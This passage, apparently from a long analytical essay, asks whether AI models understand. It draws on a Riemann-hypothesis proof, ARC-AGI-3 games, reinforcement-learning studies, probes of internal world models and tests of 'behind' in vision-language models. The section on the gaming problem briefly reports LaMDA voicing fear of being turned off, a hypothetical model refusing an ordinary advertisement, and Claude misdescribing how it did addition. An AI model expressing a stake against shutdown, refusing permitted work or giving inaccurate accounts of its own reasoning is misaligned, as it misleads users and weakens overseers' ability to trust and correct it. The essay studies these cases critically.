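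All this is about whether people understand the proof, which is a separate question from whether Claude does, since some great mathematicians have been terrible expositors. A better test would be whether Claude can answer further questions about the proof, an ability that the mathematician David Holmes, in Quanta Magazine, includes in the traditional idea of authorship. A kernel can verify the whole proof but couldn't answer such questions. If Claude could explain why the chain needs √X lifts and predict which steps would fail in a neighbouring problem, that would be better evidence of understanding than the finished proof.

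### Games without instructions

The games are in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few possible actions, such as moving or clicking on a cell. Nothing tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²,

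up to a limit of 1. A model that takes 30 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 11%. At launch, people could solve every game, and leading models scored under 1%. Such a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model never finished a level, since taking ten times as many actions as the baseline earns only 1%.

A model can answer an exam question with what it learned in training, but it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game only by playing. It has to try something, notice what changes and choose its next action accordingly. The scoring also penalizes blind trial and error. The games therefore test for beliefs about what will happen after an action, which Sutton says imitation does not provide. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game must be in its activations or its notes.

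In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A setup is the software around the model, and it can determine what the model sees after each action, how much of the earlier game the model can review, and which tools it has. Both scores came from the same network, so the difference of about 30 points comes from the setup.

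The model may have done better with the adapted setup because the standard one concealed some of its ability, as prompts without solved examples did with the word grids. The adapted setup may also have done part of the task for the model, for instance by keeping a record the model would otherwise have had to keep. Both may be true. A general-purpose notebook would not detract much from the result, because people also rely on memory to play, but hints suited to these particular games would. Without knowing which features of the setup mattered, the safest reading is that the model with the adapted setup can learn such games about as efficiently as people, and that with less help it still learns them well, but not as well as people do.

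Developers also had eight months to train models on similar games. This training teaches a model good habits, such as testing each action once before doing anything else. But it can't teach the rules of a game the model hasn't seen, and a model relying on habits alone would rarely match the human baseline on every level.

### What remains possible without a stored answer

Neither success can have come from looking up an answer, as Block's imaginary machine does. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shared drafts privately. But Mowshowitz describes Masullo's approach as distinct and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready, so the drafts are not a plausible source for a complete Lean proof.

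The models may still have recombined ideas from their training text. The quasi-Riemann proof is a clear example, and the Riemann proof grew out of Stepanov's argument. This is a weak objection to the claim that the models understand, since human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from old ideas. Understanding depends on whether a system can tell which combinations will work.

A more serious possibility is that the system found the proof by search. Because Lean rejects every invalid step, a system can propose many steps and keep those that pass, without knowing why they work. But if a proof has 100 steps and each has 10 plausible alternatives, there are 10^100 paths, far too many to try. The system must be very good at guessing which paths are promising, and much of what we call mathematical understanding is this skill. However, Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence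 behind the proof doesn't extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

The models that produced these results learned from rewards as well as from human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it already learned through imitation.

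Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

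With one attempt, the models did better after reinforcement learning. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
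| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A but eliminated its rare successes on B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. In one competition used for such tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the models with reinforcement learning kept their advantage even with many attempts per problem. But guessing can't fully explain the original models' correct answers, because Yue and colleagues had inspected those models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning.

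Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, which then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The improvement was smallest where the original model was already strong.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two operations in a row. This taught the model to combine operations it already knew, and it became better at longer chains that it had never practised. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-step problems did not produce this improvement on longer chains.

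These results are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems and found that reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities only when the problems were slightly beyond them. On problems that were much too hard, a model presumably never receives a reward and so has nothing to learn from.

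The difference between a new ability and a more reliable old one also shrinks as tasks get longer. If a proof needs 1,000 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Even if the second model only does more reliably what the first could already do, it will often finish proofs that the first almost never would.

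So the proofs and games are not evidence that imitation alone produces understanding. The experiments on reinforcement learning used much smaller models than those of late 2026, so they don't show how much each kind of training contributed to the Riemann proof. Imitation was probably necessary, because a network that had learned no mathematics from text would have had almost no chance of writing a proof worth rewarding. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn more by giving the same problems to versions of their models from before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and a realistic number of attempts.

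## What the cases share and how to test for understanding

The Riemann proof is the most impressive result in this debate, but apparently no one has published a study of Claude's activations while it worked on the proof. By contrast, researchers know a great deal about Othello-GPT's activations, but it can only predict moves in a board game.

The table compares the main cases. "Present" means that researchers could read the relevant information from the model's activations, "used" means that editing that information changed the output as expected, and "coherent" means that the model followed the rules of the domain throughout. The last column gives the best alternative to the obvious interpretation, which is that a success shows the model understands its subject and a failure shows it doesn't.

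| Case | Training | Present | Used | Coherent | New cases | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Random legal moves | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Unseen games, impossible boards | A patchwork of local rules |
| Places and dates in Llama-2 | Human text | Yes | Shown for a few neurons | Poorly within countries | Missing countries roughly, missing continents not | Associations between words |
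| Manhattan, random walks | Random routes | Yes | Yes | On short trips | New routes, most detours | It has a map but loses its place |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | Efficient routes | In part | Rarely | No | New routes, but not detours | The map is there but hard to read |
| Orbits | Simulated positions | By some methods | Not tested | Not after fine-tuning | New orbits, but not new tasks | Fine-tuning erased the force |
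| Two-step facts in Claude | Text and post-training | Yes | Often | In part | Short factual questions | Memorised shortcuts alongside |
| Defining and applying concepts | Text and post-training | Not examined | Not examined | No | Most examples, with many errors | Ambiguous or overloaded questions |
| Rooms on video | Images, text and post-training | Not examined | Not examined | Best for nearby objects | Poor outdoors and with odd sizes | Bad measurements, not bad reasoning |
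| Position in vision-language models | Images, text and post-training | Yes | Often | Height mixed up with depth | Photographs | The design supplies the location |
| Riemann proof | Text, post-training and rewards | Not examined | Not examined | The proof is | A theorem nobody had proved | An expert's idea plus checked search |
| Games without instructions | Text, post-training and rewards | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Unfamiliar games | Help from the test setup |

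Researchers who have looked inside a network have usually found some information about its subject, and the network often uses that information. Performance tends to suffer when a model must extrapolate. Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, which is success on examples similar to those in training, from extrapolation, which is success in regions that training hardly covered. A new pair of start and destination in Manhattan requires only interpolation. Scores drop sharply with frequent detours, a missing continent and a toy bed, which all require extrapolation. The exceptions are impossible Othello boards, the proof and the games. The models for the proof and the games had also learned from rewards.

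Most of the apparent conflicts arise because the experiments measured different things. The random-walk network failed a test of coherence and passed a test of whether it had a map, and both results are correct. The study of definitions did not examine any model's internals, and the study of Dallas and Austin did not test whether Claude contradicts itself about state capitals.

The models also differ greatly. Othello-GPT is tiny and was never trained on sentences, so its successes and failures are a poor guide to a chatbot whose training text included several books on Othello. GPT-4o's failures with rhyme date from 2024 and may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026. No language model has a complete row of results, and completing one for a single recent model would settle more than another dozen experiments on separate models.

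### Signs of understanding in the training data

People show that they understand something by defining it, explaining it or giving an example. Human writing is full of definitions, explanations and examples, so a model trained to reproduce that writing will produce them too, whether or not it understands them.

In an essay for the magazine Aeon, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe this difficulty for sentience, the capacity to feel, and call it the gaming problem (LSE, 2023; YFile, 2023). Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine about its "very deep fear of being turned off". From a person, this would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of feelings and much information about which descriptions people find believable. We should therefore expect it to produce such sentences whether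 or not it feels anything, and even if it has no intention to deceive. Andrews and Birch also imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron and pleads that it is miserable. They point out that their own essay, including the plea, would soon be in some model's training data.

The argument applies equally to explanations. Claude said it had carried the one, which is how schoolbooks explain addition but not how Claude had computed the sum. Post-training may worsen the problem, because human raters tend to reward answers that sound as if the writer understands.

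The loss of evidence can be put as a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(result, if the model understands) / P(result, if it does not).

As an illustration, if 99% of models that understand a concept can define it, and so can 95% of models that don't, a correct definition has a strength of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence of understanding. If models that understand the concept solve a new problem with four possible answers 90% of the time, and the others can only guess, a correct answer has a strength of 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. Correct answers to four independent problems like this have a combined strength of about 168, compared with about 1.2 for four correct definitions.

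The gaming problem therefore applies only partly to understanding. A system can imitate a report of pain without being in pain, but the only way to imitate a correct proof of a new theorem is to produce one. When "understanding" means ability, a system can game the usual signs of the ability but not the ability itself. The exception is a problem that has leaked into the training data, which eventually happens with any well-known test.

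Andrews and Birch conclude that tests for sentience must look for deep features of a system's design that imitation cannot supply. They add that no theory of consciousness can yet identify those features, because the theories rest on evidence from humans. Looking for an internal model is easier because researchers know what it should match, such as the state of an Othello board or a street map.

Andrews and Birch recommend studying animals, which have no human text to copy. An octopus that tends a wound can't be imitating what people have written about pain. The small networks are useful for studying understanding for a similar reason. Othello-GPT's training data contained moves but no explanations, so it can't have copied its internal representation of the board from anything people wrote about boards.

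### Using a map and making one

Yiling Wu argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that even if a model passed every test of whether it has and uses a map, we still wouldn't know whether it could make another one.

Wu's example has six locations, some of them joined by passages. Two systems store the same correct table of which locations are joined, and both search it by checking every location one step from the start, then every location two steps away, and so on. The first route this search finds is always a shortest one, so we can trust the answers even for pairs of locations that nobody has tested.

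Both systems then receive reports on a different environment with six locations, covering whether each of the 15 possible passages (6 × 5 / 2) exists. One system writes the reports into a new table, and the other keeps its old table. The second system has all the information it needs but no procedure for turning it into a map. Before the reports arrived, both systems gave the same answer to every possible question about the old map, so no exam on that map could have told them apart.

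Wu generalises the point in a five-row table. The version here uses simpler words and includes Wu's example for each row that has one.

| What researchers have established | What they may conclude | What needs more evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system tracks a thing across different presentations, and this affects its output | It recognises the thing across those presentations | It can learn to tell new things apart | Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature |
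| It computes answers from a rule or structure | It can apply the rule throughout the tested domain, including to new cases | It can discover the rule | Othello-GPT, addition on the 113-hour clock |
| It repeatedly learns from complete statements of a rule | It can learn by being told | It can learn from examples | A game whose rules are in the prompt |
| It repeatedly learns from sufficient observations | It can learn from evidence it is given | It can choose what to observe | ARC puzzles with solved examples |
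| It keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | It retains things under those conditions | It retains more, or for longer | – |

Choosing what to observe takes skill beyond reasoning from the results. Wu imagines two learners that may each ask 16 questions about which objects belong to a category. One asks about each of the 16 possible objects, while the other asks about the same uninformative object 16 times. They reason equally well from a complete set of answers, but only the first learner obtains a complete set.

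The games without instructions test this ability, so GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are evidence for something no experiment on Othello-GPT could establish. By Wu's reasoning, the credit belongs to everything that took part in the test, including the software around the model.

Wu's argument shows that using a map does not imply being able to make one. It does not show that any actual model is unable to make one. The same distinction applies to Othello-GPT. The network and gradient descent together constructed its board from nothing but lists of moves, but the finished network, with its weights fixed, is only known to use the board. I don't think this disqualifies it from understanding the board, since most people who understand a street map could not survey a city.

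### Why the domino never falls

Gupta and Pruthi (*Beyond World Models*, 2025) object that a system can track every state of a process and still not grasp why something happens. They claim only that having a world model is not the same as understanding, not that AI models can't understand.

One of their cases comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then test one possible divisor after another. If a divisor turns up, a row called the divisor stretch falls; otherwise, the prime stretch falls.

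Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never fell. The explanation is that 641 is prime. A system that tracks each domino can correctly answer that its neighbours never fell, and that their neighbours never fell either, but no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains the fact that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. If researchers may add any abstract state they like, they can protect the theory from every counterexample. The claim that world models amount to understanding then becomes circular, because researchers have put the understanding into the states themselves.

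This is a fair complaint about states that a theorist adds after the fact. It has less force when researchers name the state in advance and then look for it in a network. They could edit a model's activations from "prime" to "not prime" and predict that the model will expect the divisor stretch to fall. They could then describe a second domino computer with a different layout and see whether the same edit changes the model's predictions about that one too. The experiment could fail, because a model that only tracked the first machine's dominoes would have no state that affects its predictions about both machines.

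The objection holds only as a point about test design. Questions about what happens next are not enough, so a test should also include questions whose answers depend on why it happens.

### Eight steps for testing a concept

The cases and objections suggest a procedure for testing whether a model understands a given concept:

1. State the concept, and say whether "understanding" means ability, an internal model or reference.
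2. Write questions that word associations and other familiar cues cannot answer.
3. Compute a floor from simple features of the input.
4. Ask the model to define the concept, apply it and judge its own answers.
5. Change the facts or the layout, so that the cues and the right answer come apart.
6. Edit the internal state that should represent the concept, and check whether the answers that depend on it change to match.
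7. Teach the model a new instance, once by stating the rule and once by giving only examples.
8. Give people the same questions.

Testers should write down what each result would mean before they see any scores. Garg recommends this for floors in particular.

### Testing "behind"

The word "behind" is a good example because a model can learn a lot about it from text and captions and researchers have recently tested multimodal models on parts of its meaning.

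The definition of "behind" has to fix a viewpoint, because a chair has its own back, which may not face away from the camera. Suppose the test uses what an English speaker would mean from the camera's position, which is that one object is behind another if it is farther away in roughly the same direction. Lee and colleagues accept anything within 90 degrees of directly behind, which includes nearly everything farther away. Most people are probably stricter, so the test should keep to clear cases. "Understanding" here means having an internal model of the scene and using it to answer.

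A test can easily block word associations, such as a sofa often being behind a coffee table, by showing each pair of objects equally often in either order. A visual cue is harder to block. Objects on the same floor appear higher in a photograph the farther away they are, so "higher means farther" is a good rule of thumb. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that this rule gave the right answer to 81% of the depth questions in one widely used benchmark and the wrong answer to 11%. To remove this advantage, they built a set of pictures in which two objects sit on the inside of a tunnel, each at a fixed distance from the camera and in any of 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling. The same object is farther away in all 256 resulting layouts.

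For the floor, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, supply a useful number. In photographs where two objects were at clearly different heights, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time. A program that only compared heights would therefore score 76%. If a model scored 80% on such photographs (an illustrative figure), it would have closed

(0.80 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 0.16

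of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. With pictures in which height is no guide, the floor drops to 0.50 and the same 80% would close 60% of the gap.

Garg gives an example of how much the choice of questions matters. Researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On comparisons of numbers, a predictor that saw only the wording scored 97% to 99%, so the probes' success there was little evidence that they detected anything more than wording. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on translations from Spanish, the wording predictor scored 49%, no better than chance, while the probes scored 97%.

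The next test is to ask for definitions. Hardly any model will fail to define "behind", so a correct definition is little evidence of understanding, though a failure would be strong evidence against it. The same is true of consistency tests. A model that says the cup is behind the vase should agree that the vase is in front of the cup. Lee and colleagues also check for symmetry, by which a ball slightly to the left of directly behind should be as acceptable as one equally far to the right. Contradictions would count against the model, but consistent answers would not count for much, because a model that always called the higher object the one behind would never contradict itself about the cup and the vase.

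The changed layouts are more revealing. Zou and Marttinen generated scenes in which the closer object was higher in the picture and the two objects looked equally large. They asked models which object was closer to the camera, so their results cover only the depth part of "behind". Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when height and size both pointed to the right answer, and 42.8% when height pointed to the wrong one. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 98.6% and 7.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's answers almost always followed the height cue. Telling Qwen not to rely on such cues made it slightly less accurate.

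More training on spatial questions does not reliably help. Min and colleagues fine-tuned three models on up to two million of them. For NVILA-Lite-2B, the gap between questions where the rule works and questions where it fails shrank from 34 points to 3 on one benchmark, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap grew from 22 to 37 on another.

### Editing the depth order

A model that gets these pictures wrong may still represent the depth correctly. Zou and Marttinen averaged the activations for the image patches covering each object and found a direction v for which

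z = v · (average for object A − average for object B)

is positive when A is closer and negative when B is. In the scenes with misleading heights, this reading was right 99.0% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, against 42.8% for the model's answers. When a plain grey image replaced the scene, the reading was right only 63% of the time, so it depends mostly on the picture.

They then strengthened whatever order the model already had:

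new activation for A = old activation + α × (sign of z) × v

new activation for B = old activation − α × (sign of z) × v,

where α sets the size of the edit. The edit never uses the right answer, since the sign comes from the model's own activations. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. Random directions made almost no difference, and reversing the edit pushed the answers the other way. In Gemma-4-12B, where the depth order was also easy to read, accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 37.6%. On real photographs the gains were smaller for Qwen as well, from 75.0% to 80.6% when height was misleading.

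The height cue itself also appears to affect the answers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes an edit that flips the internal codes for height in two models. After the edit, depth answers that had followed the "higher means farther" rule changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than other depth answers.

A full test would include related questions, as Gupta and Pruthi's objection requires. After an edit that swaps the depth order, the model should also change its answers about which object is in front, which one a person walking away from the camera would reach first, and why part of the cup is out of sight. If all of these answers change together, the edited state functions as a depth order. If only the choice between "A" and "B" changes, the edit may just make one reply more likely.

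Two imaginary models show how these results fit together. The figures are illustrative and assume that the farther object is higher in 76% of the photographs.

| Illustrative result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all photographs | 80% | 80% |
| Correct where the farther object is higher | 81% | 94% |
| Correct where the farther object is lower | 78% | 35% |
| Depth order readable by a probe | 95% | 95% |
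| Related answers that change after an edit | 85% | 10% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two models equal, and so would a probe. Model A makes more mistakes on typical photographs, but it bases its answers on depth, which is what "behind" refers to. Model B has the same information but mostly relies on height. I think A understands this part of the concept imperfectly, while B, on this evidence, does not use the information it has. Qwen3-VL-8B is between the two.

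### Teaching a new convention

The seventh step can use a real difference between languages. According to Lee and colleagues, English, Hausa and Tamil follow different conventions for describing positions relative to objects without a front, such as a ball. The table shows what speakers following each convention would call two positions, as seen by the viewer.

| Position of the object | English | Hausa | Tamil |
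|---|---|---|---|
| On the far side of the ball | Behind | In front | Behind |
| On the viewer's right of the ball | Right | Right | Left |

Testers could first state the Hausa convention in English and ask the model to use it to describe new pictures. Success would show that the model can learn by being told. In a fresh conversation, they could show it only two pictures, one for each position, with a speaker's labels, which are enough to identify which of the three conventions the speaker follows. Success across many such pairs would show that the model can learn from observations. Finally, they could let the model choose which unlabelled pictures to ask about. If it asked only about objects on the far side, it could not distinguish the English convention from the Tamil one.

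Failure at this stage would not be evidence that the model misunderstands the English word. Many English speakers would be slow to learn the Hausa convention, and by Wu's argument, applying a rule and learning a new one need separate evidence.

The last step is to show people the same pictures with the same wording. People also use height to judge distance, so the misleading scenes might fool them too. If they got 97% right (again an illustrative figure), a model's score of 43% would show a failure of the model. If they got 60%, the pictures would probably contain too little information about depth, and the model's score would be much weaker evidence of such a failure. Zou and Marttinen left several accurate depth cues in their scenes, including a chequered floor and fog, but human scores are needed to show that these are enough.
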